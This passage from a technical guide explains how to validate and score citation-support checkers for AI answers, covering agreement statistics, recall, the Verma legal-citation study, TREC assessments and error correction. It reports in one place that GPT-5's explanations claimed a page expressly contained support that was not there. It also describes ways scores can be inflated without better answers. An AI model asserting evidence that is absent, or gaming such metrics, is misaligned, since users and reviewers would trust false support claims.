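A checker can wrongly pass a claim that goes beyond its source or flag one that the source supports. A public benchmark can't show how often either mistake happens with a particular product, because subjects, sources and typical errors differ. Godbole and Jia found that checkers misjudge the accuracy of some systems more than others, so results from testing on one system's answers may not hold for another's. Anyone planning to rely on a checker should compare its verdicts with those of careful people on a sample of the answers it will judge.

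### Drawing and labelling a sample

If only 5% of claims have a fault, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten faulty ones, too few to learn much from. A stratified sample avoids this by taking a set number of claims from each group. Zhang and colleagues drew 70 claim-quotation pairs: 30 that their judge model had labelled fully supported, 30 partially supported, and 10 unsupported or contradicted. Two people then labelled all 70.

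One of the two people disagreed with the judge on six pairs and the other on eight. In every case, the person rated the support higher than the judge did. Neither rejected any of the 30 pairs that the judge had passed.

That is encouraging, but 30 pairs can't rule out a modest number of misses. If 5% of the claims the judge passes were faulty, a sample of 30 would still contain no faulty claims about one time in five. The passed claims are also usually the largest group. If a judge passes 900 claims out of 1,000, a 5% error rate among them means 45 missed faults. Estimates for the whole set of answers therefore have to weight each group by its size in that set.

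The people labelling the sample should work separately and without seeing the checker's verdicts, which could sway them when they are unsure. *GANDR* (2026) tests a tool for auditing legal answers. Two annotators with legal training followed this procedure to label 148 claims and agreed on 131. Measured against those 131 labels, the tool caught 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, and 80.2% of its flags were correct.

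Leaving out the 17 disputed claims probably makes the tool look more accurate than it is, since claims that lawyers disagree on are likely to be hard for software too. A better test would have a third person settle the disputes and report the results with and without those claims. The annotators were also collaborators on the project, which *GANDR* acknowledges as a possible source of bias.

Two annotators can also agree and both be wrong. In the dataset of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, an expert reviewed labels that two annotators had agreed on and confirmed all of them in one part but only 83.3% in the other, though both samples were small.

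A vote among several models is cheaper than human labelling but can't replace it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that each model has its own threshold for calling a claim supported. A majority vote combines those thresholds without showing whether the result is right.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who mark almost everything as supported will agree most of the time, even if they barely read the claims. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

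κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the annotators would match if each assigned labels at random but in the same proportions as before. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented sets of 100 claims, both labelled by the same two people.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
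|---|---|---|
| Both chose "supported" | 45 | 90 |
| Both chose "unsupported" | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first chose "unsupported" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second chose "unsupported" | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| κ | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the balanced set, each annotator marks half the claims as supported, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%. In the lopsided set, each marks 95% as supported, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. The annotators disagree on ten claims in each set, but κ is good for the balanced set and worse than chance for the lopsided one.

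In *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), three legal analysts labelled the same ten citations from legal briefs and were unanimous on eight. But a version of κ for several annotators was −0.07. Verma attributed this to the imbalance between the labels and preferred Gwet's AC1, which was 0.85.

Both κ and AC1 can mislead. Only one pattern of labels gives 80% unanimity and a κ of −0.07: the analysts gave the same label to all eight unanimous citations, and one analyst dissented on each of the other two. The low κ is therefore not evidence that the analysts were guessing. But the high AC1 doesn't show that they could agree on the rarer label, because they never did. Gwet's AC1 would also be high, at 0.89, for the lopsided set above, although those annotators never agreed on an unsupported claim. The best remedy is to use a sample with plenty of both labels and to report the full table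 of counts along with any statistic.

When the labels are ordered, such as full, partial and no support, a weighted κ counts large disagreements more heavily. With the quadratic weights that Zhang and colleagues used, confusing full support with none counts four times as much as confusing full with partial. One of their annotators never differed from the judge by more than one step, so weighting raised κ from 0.86 to 0.91. The other differed by more than one step once, and κ rose only from 0.81 to 0.83.

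### Recall and false positives for each kind of error

Once the human labels are settled, the checker can be measured by its recall, which is the share of unsupported claims it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of supported claims it flags. For finding over-reading, "unsupported" should include every claim that lacks full support. By the first annotator's labels, Zhang and colleagues' judge flagged all 36 such claims in the sample and 4 of the 34 fully supported ones, a false positive rate of 12%.

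Many studies also report precision, the share of flags that are correct, but precision depends on how common unsupported claims are. Suppose a checker has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. If half of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it raises 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 89% of its flags are correct. If only 5% are unsupported, it raises 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, and precision drops to 30%. Precision measured on a balanced test set can therefore be much higher than precision in everyday use.

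Recall should be measured separately for each kind of error, because a checker that catches every changed number may still miss most dropped hedges. Each kind needs enough examples for a precise estimate. If a checker catches 16 of 20 dropped hedges, its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. For comparison, *Verified Misguidance* (2026) validated its judge on 200 examples for each of five classification tasks, with three annotators per example.

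### Legal citations to the wrong page

Verma's study shows how much recall can vary with the kind of error. American lawyers usually cite a court decision by volume and first page, and often add the exact page that supports their point. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, treated them as valid, and created faulty versions in three ways:

- replacing the cited case with one from an unrelated document;
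- replacing it with another case cited in the same document, which was possible only for the court opinions;
- keeping the case and changing only the exact page.

Each model received the paragraph with the citation marked. It also received the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation gave no exact page. It then had to say whether the cited text supported the point, yes or no, and explain why.

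The fourteen model configurations caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case, and 74–93% of citations to another case from the same opinion. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. False positive rates ran from 4.1% to 43.7% on opinions and from 5.4% to 52.0% on briefs. Five of the configurations show the range:

| Model | Opinions: wrong pages caught | Opinions: valid citations flagged | Briefs: wrong pages caught | Briefs: valid citations flagged |
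|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.5% | 43.7% | 71.8% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |

A checker's recall means little without its false positive rate. GPT-4o had the highest recall on citations to the wrong page of a court opinion, but it also rejected a third of the valid citations. GPT-4o-mini's recall was almost the same as that of GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, but it flagged valid citations at nearly the same rate as faulty ones.

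Verma traces the missed errors to overlap in topic. Another page of the same decision usually concerns the same dispute and often the same law, and the models treated this overlap as support. In one example, a paragraph quotes a court as holding that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the page supplied to the model is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a supporting sentence that isn't on the page. In about two-thirds of the misses Verma examined, GPT-5's explanation asserted that the page expressly contained the point, so a reviewer who read only the explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

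Most of the wrong-page examples included a quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page, so a plain text search would have caught the error.

Verma then tried a prompt that told the models to look for any quoted words, to judge the page itself and not the case in general, and not to claim that the page "expressly states" something unless the words were there. The prompt also included an example of a wrong page on the right topic. Recall on wrong pages rose by 10–28 percentage points for opinions and 7–36 for briefs, but false positive rates also rose, by 1–25 points.

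Verma concludes that the prompt made models flag more in general without making them more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose recall on opinions rose from 59.2% to 77.9% while its false positive rate tripled to 36.4%. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because recall rose from 36.5% to 51.5% while the false positive rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. A team that wants to use such a prompt should measure how it changes both recall and the false positive rate on its own model.

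The test labels aren't perfect. The legal analysts checked 23 citations from each dataset, and their labels matched the assumed ones 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. A decision can make the same point on two pages, so some "wrong" pages may support the claim, and the models' true recall may be a little higher than reported. The altered citations are a controlled test of whether a model can tell a relevant page from a supporting one. Verma doesn't suggest that AI systems typically make such citation errors.

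A second legal test found the same weakness. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs and gave models search tools to find them. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misrepresented rulings and 52.8% of wrong pages. It missed some of the wrong pages because it had to find page numbers itself and had poor access to them. Its overall recall was 84.4%, but its F1 score was 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its flags were false.

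### Benchmark results by error type

Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who sort citation errors in scientific papers into nine kinds, tested eight newer models. Each model labeled every citation as correct or as one of the nine errors. Their main measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

The models' macro-F1 scores ranged from 89.8 to 96.9 out of 100 when all nine error types were merged into a single "incorrect" category. On the full ten categories, the largest Qwen model tested scored highest at 60.1, followed by GPT-6.1-sol at 59.1. Letting the models reason before answering raised the ten-category score by 13 points on average, but the two-category score by only 1.4.

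The scores by category show where the difficulty lies. These are the ranges across the eight models with reasoning turned on:

| Category | F1, from 0 to 1 | Examples in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No Evidence | 0.92–0.99 | 431 |
| Numeric Error | 0.73–0.87 | 85 |
| Over-Generalization | 0.28–0.53 | 74 |
| Over-Specific | 0.17–0.52 | 61 |
| Partial Evidence | 0.19–0.43 | 25 |

The models did worst on Over-Generalization and Partial Evidence, the categories closest to over-reading. These categories hardly affect the two-way score because they make up only 99 of the 949 incorrect citations. A checker that accepted all 99 and made no other mistake would still have a two-way macro-F1 of about 93.

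However, a low score for a category doesn't mean that the models missed those errors. If a model labels an over-generalisation as Partial Evidence, the ten-way score counts the answer as wrong even though the model flagged the error. Someone choosing a checker needs to know what share of over-generalisations it flags under any label, which neither score measures.

The two-way scores also need caution because they don't fit the category scores. Merging the error categories leaves the "correct" category unchanged, and no model's F1 for that category exceeded 0.86. Even with a perfect score on the merged errors, the two-way average couldn't be higher than 93 out of 100, yet most of the reported values are. One set of figures must contain a mistake or use a different calculation.

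### Why the legal and scientific results are compatible

Scores above 90 on scientific citations may seem to conflict with a recall of 37–61% on wrong pages. But the two studies gave models different work:

| | Verma | Liu, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty examples | The right case with the wrong page, in the hardest set | Mostly altered sentences and citations with no supporting evidence |
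| Evidence | A page of a court decision, often on the same dispute | A short passage chosen to go with the citation |
| Task | Decide whether the text supports the point | Choose among ten defined categories, later merged into two |
| Measure | Recall and false positive rate | F1 |

Models caught nearly all of the easy examples in both studies, where unrelated cases in one are much like citations with no evidence in the other. Wrong pages are harder to catch because their text shares the claim's topic and vocabulary. Results on Verma's hardest test depend on such cases, but nearly half of the errors in the scientific dataset are the easier No Evidence type.

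The list of error definitions may also have helped the models on the scientific test by specifying what to look for. Some of the difference could also come from model improvements, since the newest models Verma tested, such as GPT-5.4, are older than GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Running the same models on both datasets would separate the effect of newer models from that of harder examples.

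### Human and model judgements at TREC

A large comparison at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) showed that human labels contain errors too. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 45 systems and paired each sentence with the first passage it cited. Trained assessors from NIST (the US standards institute) and the model GPT-4o both labelled the pairs as full, partial or no support.

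On 22 topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels. Their 6,742 judgements matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time, and the published totals imply a κ of only about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, choosing "no support" for 18% of the pairs, while the assessors chose it for 35%.

On 14 other topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72%, which implies a κ of about 0.57. The comparison isn't exact because the topics differed, but the assessors probably adopted the model's label in some cases where they were unsure, so annotators who are testing a checker shouldn't see its verdicts.

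Thakur and colleagues then had another person rejudge 537 of the disagreements. Among those from the first 22 topics, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. The corresponding κ values, 0.29 and −0.03, aren't comparable with ordinary ones because every pair in this sample was already a disagreement, so the new judge could agree with at most one side. The result suggests that the assessors made many mistakes, though it rests on one person's judgement.

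Some of those mistakes were oversights. One passage gives the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as 19 and calls their romance "perfectly age-appropriate", but an assessor found no support in it for a sentence that made exactly those points. Other assessors marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't contain the fact, perhaps because they already knew it. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, or rated a claim as partially supported when it only shared a theme with the passage.

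In another example, the answer states that "some partners" reportedly took advantage of Swift's naivety, but the passage reports this about only one, John Mayer. The assessor labeled this full support, and GPT-4o labeled it partial support. Thakur and colleagues count GPT-4o's label as the mistake, but it is the better label by the standard for over-reading, because the answer turns one partner into several.

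GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 45 systems in a similar order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.79, where 1 means identical order. A checker can therefore be good enough to compare systems but too unreliable to decide whether a particular sentence should reach a reader. The 2025 track used the same three labels, with GPT-OSS 120B as the automatic judge (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

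### Telling noise from an unclear standard

The Joe Jonas label is noise. The assessor would probably change it if someone pointed to the words in the passage. Errors like this tend to be scattered across all kinds of claims, and a second reading or a third annotator removes many of them.

Review can make even experts' labels much more accurate. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to judge claims from long AI research reports. The researchers already knew whether each claim was true. Working alone, the specialists were right 60.8% of the time. Under a review procedure, a checker that disagreed with a label had to submit evidence, and a person decided whether to change the label. After three further rounds, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%. Judging whether a claim is true is harder than comparing it with one passage, but the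 same procedure would work for support labels.

Disagreements caused by an unclear standard cluster around one type of claim, and one side is consistently stricter. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person and a model judged 521 fields in bibliography entries, and their agreement (κ) was 0.67. Much of the disagreement came from two fields. For publication type, the model marked every mismatch as false, while the person followed a guideline that treated related types as partly correct. The two also differed over identifiers that pointed to a preprint instead of the published version. Without those two fields, κ was 0.84.

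Similarly, in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because the model applied the label "overstated" more strictly. Adding annotators wouldn't solve a problem like this, because a majority vote would depend on which annotators the team happened to hire. The team has to decide how strictly to apply the label, add that rule and an example to the instructions, and relabel the affected claims.

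Some disagreement remains even after careful review, because the text allows more than one reading. When Seo and colleagues looked for faulty benchmark labels, two people reviewed each of 344 suspect items and initially agreed on only 52.4%. After a second look, the researchers attributed 68 of the disagreements with the official label to model error and judged the other 276 items mislabelled or ambiguous.

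In 38% of the ambiguous items, the document gave incomplete or indirect information, such as only part of a person's name. Another 30% had wording with several meanings, 20% depended on outside knowledge, and 10% on rounding or precision.

Ambiguous items can change which checker seems best. MiniCheck matched the official labels on these items more often than any other model, which raised its original score and helps explain why it dropped in the ranking after the clean-up. OpenAI's o1 did worse on them than a much smaller Llama model. Two of the strongest models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of the clear items but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks follow different conventions for doubtful cases, so a high score on such items may just mean that a model follows the same conventions as the benchmark.

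Incorrect labels can also distort measured recall. In Seo and colleagues' sample of CNN news summaries, the number of items labeled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 after the review. A checker tested on the original labels would have scored lower for accepting claims that were supported or arguable.

Mixed evidence causes similar errors. In *AmbiFC* (2021), a model received the relevant sentences for claims that annotators had labelled supported. The model called a claim refuted 9.7% of the time when all the sentences favoured it, and 33.0% of the time when some favoured it and others went against it. A test set should give such cases their own label, and the checker's results on them should be reported separately.

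### Building test pairs that differ in one detail

Real answers may contain too few examples of each kind of over-reading to measure recall well. Test pairs fill that gap. Each pair has one span and two claims that differ in a single detail, so that the span supports one claim and not the other. Here is an invented span:

> Among 600 night-shift nurses, those who napped before work made fewer medication errors. Napping may also improve mood.

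| What changes | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Napping may improve mood. | Napping improves mood. |
| Population | Napping before work was linked to fewer medication errors among night-shift nurses. | Napping before work was linked to fewer medication errors among nurses. |
| Causal verb | Napping before work was linked to fewer medication errors among night-shift nurses. | Napping before work reduced medication errors among night-shift nurses. |

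To make such pairs, the tester starts with a claim that two people have independently judged fully supported and changes one detail. Someone who doesn't know the intended label then judges the new version, because the change may not affect the verdict. If the population claim ended with "among nurses in this study", the span would still support it, since every participant was a nurse.

The set also needs harmless changes to measure false positives. Without them, a checker could do well by flagging anything that departs from the source's wording. For example, replacing "napped" with "took a nap", or "600" with "hundreds of", leaves the claim supported.

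A checker might also learn to mark confident claims as unsupported without reading the span. Changing the source while keeping the claim fixed tests for this. The claim "Napping improves mood" is unsupported if the span reads "Napping may also improve mood", but supported if it reads "Napping also improves mood". A checker that uses only the claim will get one of the two wrong.

Language models can draft these pairs, but people need to inspect them. When Verma asked a model to make subtle changes to legal passages, it often altered text that belonged to other citations or introduced unrelated errors, so the study changed only the citations. A program that compares the two versions word by word can reject any draft with unintended changes, and a person can then confirm the label.

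The fairest way to score the results is by pair, with credit only when the checker passes the supported claim and flags the unsupported one. A checker that flags everything would catch every unsupported claim but get no pairs right. Because people choose how many pairs of each kind to write, the results show which errors the checker can detect, but not how often those errors occur in real answers. Measuring their frequency requires a sample of real answers.

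## Turning verdicts into scores

Developers combine a checker's verdicts into scores to compare systems or to track one system over time. Most of these scores are fractions whose meaning depends on which claims the denominator includes.

### Support rates and citation coverage

Zhang and colleagues calculate four rates. As an invented example, suppose a set of answers contains 100 claims. Of these, 80 have a citation, and 75 have at least one genuine quotation, meaning the quoted words appear in the source. The quotations fully support 45 of those 75 claims and partially support another 24.

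| Score | Claims counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation coverage | Those with a citation | All claims | 80/100 = 80% |
| Strict support rate | Those with full support | Claims with a genuine quotation | 45/75 = 60% |
| Lenient support rate | Those with full or partial support | Claims with a genuine quotation | 69/75 = 92% |
| Certified claim rate | Those with a citation, a genuine quotation and full support | All claims | 45/100 = 45% |

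The two support rates exclude claims without a genuine quotation, so a system can score well on them while leaving many claims uncited. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Opus 5 had nearly the same strict support rate (36.2% and 37.8%), but their certified claim rates were 13.2% and 37.1%.

If a system cites sources without quoting them, the score's denominator can be either the cited claims or all claims. Studies also differ on which sources may support a claim. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) counts a statement as supported if any source in the same answer supports it, which is a looser standard than checking only the source cited for that statement.

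### Citation recall and precision

Many studies report citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. Citation recall differs from a checker's recall, which is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. It usually treats each sentence as one statement and uses an entailment classifier as the checker:

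1. Join all the passages cited for a statement into one text.
2. Give the statement a recall of 1 if this text entails it. Give it 0 if the text doesn't, or if the statement has no citation.
3. Average these values over all statements to get citation recall.
4. Give every citation a precision of 0 if its statement has a recall of 0.
5. For the other statements, test each cited passage alone. If it entails the statement, its citation gets 1.
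6. If it doesn't, remove it and test the remaining passages together. If they still entail the statement, the citation is irrelevant and gets 0. If they no longer do, the citation was needed and gets 1.
7. Average these values over all citations to get citation precision.

The sixth step can give odd results. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and is 500 metres long" and cites three pages. The first gives the date, and the other two give the length. Together they entail the sentence, so recall is 1. The procedure marks the second and third pages irrelevant, because neither is enough alone and the sentence still has full support if either one is removed. Precision is therefore one in three, although removing both pages would leave the length without a source.

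Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking human judges about partial support. They count a partially supporting citation if the citations together fully support the statement and none does so alone, so all three pages would count. Gao and colleagues knew that their method penalised some partial support unfairly, but had no model that could reliably detect partial support.

Scoring by sentence instead of by claim also causes errors. *ALiiCE* describes a sentence with two claims in which one citation supports both claims and another supports only the second. Scoring by sentence treats the second citation as redundant, even though it is a reasonable citation for the words beside it.

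ALCE's classifier agreed with human judgements 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. People accepted about a third of the citations it marked as irrelevant. *An Evaluation Framework for Attributed Information Retrieval using Large Language Models* (Djeddal, Erbacher and colleagues, 2024) found a much weaker match on a different set of questions, with a correlation with human labels of about 0.35 for both measures.

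### Scoring the drug X answer

All the claims in the drug X answer have a citation, so its citation coverage is 100%. Its support rates depend on whether the checker counts sentences or claims:

| Unit | Full | Partial | None | Strict support rate | Lenient support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Claim | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

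Both rows show rates for the same answer. The strict rate falls and the lenient rate rises because the first sentence contains two claims, both partially supported.

Some evaluations combine the labels into a score. At TREC 2024, Thakur and colleagues gave a citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision is the total divided by the number of citations, and weighted recall is the total divided by the number of sentences. If an answer has three sentences, one with a fully supporting citation, one with a partially supporting citation and one with no citation, precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

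Half credit is a poor choice for measuring over-reading. An answer that exaggerates in every sentence would score 0.5, the same as an answer with half its sentences fully supported and half unsupported. Reporting the strict and lenient rates separately distinguishes the two answers.

Sentence length also affects the strict rate, because a long sentence has more details that may be unsupported. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 59.3% of Claude Opus 5's claim sentences under 25 words were fully supported, but only 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. GPT-5.4 did better in every length band, so shorter sentences don't fully explain its higher overall score. Comparing systems within length bands is a simple way to check whether sentence length accounts for a difference in their scores.

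### From claims to whole answers

Even when most claims are supported, few answers may be fully supported, because an answer fails if even one of its claims is unsupported. If each claim has a 0.89 probability of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has a 0.89²⁰, or about 10%, chance of being fully supported. For an answer with five claims, the chance is about 56%.

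Claims in the same answer are probably not independent, however, because they often rely on the same passages, so one poor search can leave many of them without support. Suppose 100 answers have 20 claims each, and 11% of the claims (220) are unsupported. If all 220 are in 11 answers, the other 89 answers are fully supported, but if they are spread out with at least two in every answer, no answer is fully supported.

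Real errors seem to cluster in certain answers. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, but slightly more than half of its answers were fully supported. If errors were independent, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported. Differences in answer length could explain part of the gap, because long answers contribute more statements to the 30%. The safest approach is to count fully supported answers directly.

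### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

All these rates depend on a checker that misses some faults and raises some false alarms. If its recall and false positive rate are known from a labelled sample, a standard formula can correct the share of claims it flags:

true unsupported rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

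Suppose a checker has a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and flags 25% of claims. The formula gives (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.30, so 30% of claims are unsupported. In a set of 1,000 claims, 300 would be unsupported, and the checker would flag 180 of those plus 70 of the 700 supported claims, which makes 250 flags, or 25%.

If the same checker flags only 12% of claims, the corrected rate is 0.02 / 0.50 = 4%, so the raw figure is now too high, where in the first case it was too low. With this checker, the raw figure is right only when 20% of claims are unsupported, because missed faults and false alarms then cancel out.

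Correcting the strict rate requires defining "unsupported" as anything short of full support. The lenient rate needs its own recall and false positive rate, with "unsupported" defined as no support at all.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the checker makes mistakes at the same rates on the labelled sample and the answers being scored. The sample can contain a larger share of unsupported claims than the answers do, but the kinds of error have to be similar. If the errors in the sample are mostly changed numbers and those in the answers are mostly dropped hedges, the measured recall will probably be too high and the corrected rate too low.

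This is a particular problem when comparing systems. Suppose 30% of claims are unsupported in both system A and system B, but B's errors are subtler, so the checker's recall is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. With a false positive rate of 0.10 for both, the checker flags 25% of A's claims and 19% of B's. Correcting both with A's recall gives 30% for A and 18% for B, so B looks much better only because its errors are harder to catch.

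*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found large differences of this kind on exam questions. For one judge on biology questions, the formula's denominator (recall minus false positive rate) was 0.53 for answers from one model and 0.18 for answers from another. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the denominator separately for each model and reporting the difference.

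The checker's recall must also exceed its false positive rate, or the formula is useless. Even with a good checker, the flagged rate can fall below the false positive rate by chance, making the estimate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero. If a checker flags nothing, there is nothing to correct, and *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns that when a checker has low recall, readers can infer almost nothing about the true rate from a flagged rate near zero.

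Finally, the error rates and the flagged rate have to use the same unit, so error rates measured on claims can't be used to correct a count of flagged answers. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it would flag at least one claim in 88% of 20-claim answers in which every claim is supported.

### Adding the sampling error

A corrected rate is uncertain because both the scored claims and the labelled claims are samples. In the formula below, F is the flagged rate among n scored claims and U is the corrected unsupported rate. R is the recall, measured on j unsupported claims, and P is the false positive rate, measured on k supported claims. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives:

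standard error = √[F(1 − F)/n + U²R(1 − R)/j + (1 − U)²P(1 − P)/k] / (R − P)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Suppose the checker has scored 1,000 claims, and people have labelled 100 unsupported and 100 supported claims to measure its error rates. If it flags 25%, the corrected rate is 30% plus or minus 11 percentage points. If it flags 12%, the corrected rate is 4% plus or minus 12 points, so the data are consistent with no unsupported claims.

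Scoring more claims would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. Scoring a million would only shrink the first margin from 11 points to 10, while using 400 labelled claims of each kind would cut it to about 7. In the second case, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so labelling more supported claims would help most. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten claims of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. They also adjust the interval slightly for small samples.

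The formula treats claims as independent, which makes the interval too narrow if errors cluster. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by resampling whole documents. For citation checking, a program would draw answers at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it had as many as the original. It would then draw new values for the checker's error rates from their likely range and calculate the corrected rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

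### Raising a score without improving the answers

The easiest way to get a high support rate is to copy a source. When Gao and colleagues returned the top search result as the answer and cited it, both citation scores were 99.4 out of 100, but the text was far too long to read like a normal answer. Returning only the first two sentences fixed the length and still scored 98.7, but those answers contained 18.9% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's.

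Claiming less can also raise a system's score. If the drug X answer kept only its last sentence, about the study's size and length, its strict support rate would be 100%, but the user wouldn't learn what the drug does. A system can also refuse difficult questions. One of the four search engines that Liu and colleagues tested gave no answer to 22.7% of queries, while the others almost always answered. Liu and colleagues didn't find that refusing improved that engine's scores, but a fair comparison should still include the refusal rate.

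Measuring how much of the needed information an answer contains discourages both tactics, though it can reward padding. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) found that longer answers tended to score higher on such a measure, and suggested that the automatic evaluation did not penalise wordiness. The systems also differed in other ways, so length may not be the cause. A word limit reduces the temptation to pad, and Upadhyay and colleagues set a 400-word limit at TREC 2025.

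Longer spans and extra citations make support more likely, but they can leave the reader with more text to search. Citation precision penalises irrelevant sources, but it doesn't penalise citing a whole page when a sentence would be enough. Some longer quotations are better, though. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for quotations that supported every point of a claim, the quotations grew by about 27% and the strict support rate rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini's strict support rate also rose, but it cited fewer of its claims, so its certified claim rate fell from 13.2% to 8.3%.

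Developers can change the score without changing the answer by dividing it into claims differently. Splitting the claim about the drug X study's size and length into two raises the strict rate from 25% to 40%. Merging the other three claims into one instead raises the strict rate to 50%. It also raises the lenient rate to 100%, because the unsupported mechanism is now part of a partially supported claim.

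Using the same checker to select and score answers can inflate the score. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one set of questions, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points, but the human score rose by only 4.6. On another set, the gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9. The selection improved the answers, but it also favoured those whose faults the checker missed. A second checker, or a sample of answers scored by people, gives a fairer score.

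### What a report should state

Readers need enough detail to recalculate the scores and to judge whether two systems are comparable. A report should include:

- **Counts:** the number of questions, refusals, answers, claims, cited claims and claims with each support label, so that readers can choose their own denominator.
- **Claims:** how the software split and filtered the answers, its extraction coverage, and the average number and length of claims per answer.
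- **Citations and spans:** which claims each citation covers, and whether the checker read a quotation, a passage or a whole page.
- **Checker:** the model, version, instructions and threshold. Zhang and colleagues' strict support rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 73.5% with one judge and 53.6% with another, on the same answers.
- **Checker errors:** recall and false positive rate for each system compared, with the number of human labels behind them.
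- **Results:** strict and lenient support rates, citation coverage and the share of fully supported answers, both raw and corrected where possible, with confidence intervals.
- **Repeat runs:** the range of scores when the system answers the same questions again. Claude Opus 5's certified claim rate was 37.1% in one run and 43.4% in the next.
- **Usefulness:** a separate measure of whether the answers contain what users asked for.

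## What measurements of current systems have found

Researchers who have run checks like these on current models, search engines and research tools have published support rates from under 3% to over 90%. Part of that spread reflects real differences between the systems, but much of it comes from how each team defined a claim, a source and a pass.

### Clinical answers with verbatim quotations

Zhang and colleagues wanted questions that their four guidelines could answer, so they chose 74 subsections and had GPT-4o mini write three questions from each, 222 in total. Of each three, one asks for a fact in the subsection, one describes a patient, and one asks how to discuss the subject with a patient. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions generated with the same prompts. One approved them all, and the other approved 130 and suggested new wording for five.

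DeepSeek V4 Flash selected guideline sections once for each question, and all fourteen models received the same selection, so poor retrieval can't explain the differences between models. In a separate test, its selections included the subsection the question was based on about 92% of the time, so the evidence for a good answer was nearly always available. Zhang and colleagues describe this setup as close to a best case.

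The table gives the results as percentages of each model's claims. A claim counts as fully supported only if it has a quotation that appears in the source and supports every point in the claim. The last two columns come from follow-up experiments with a changed prompt and with a search for missing evidence.

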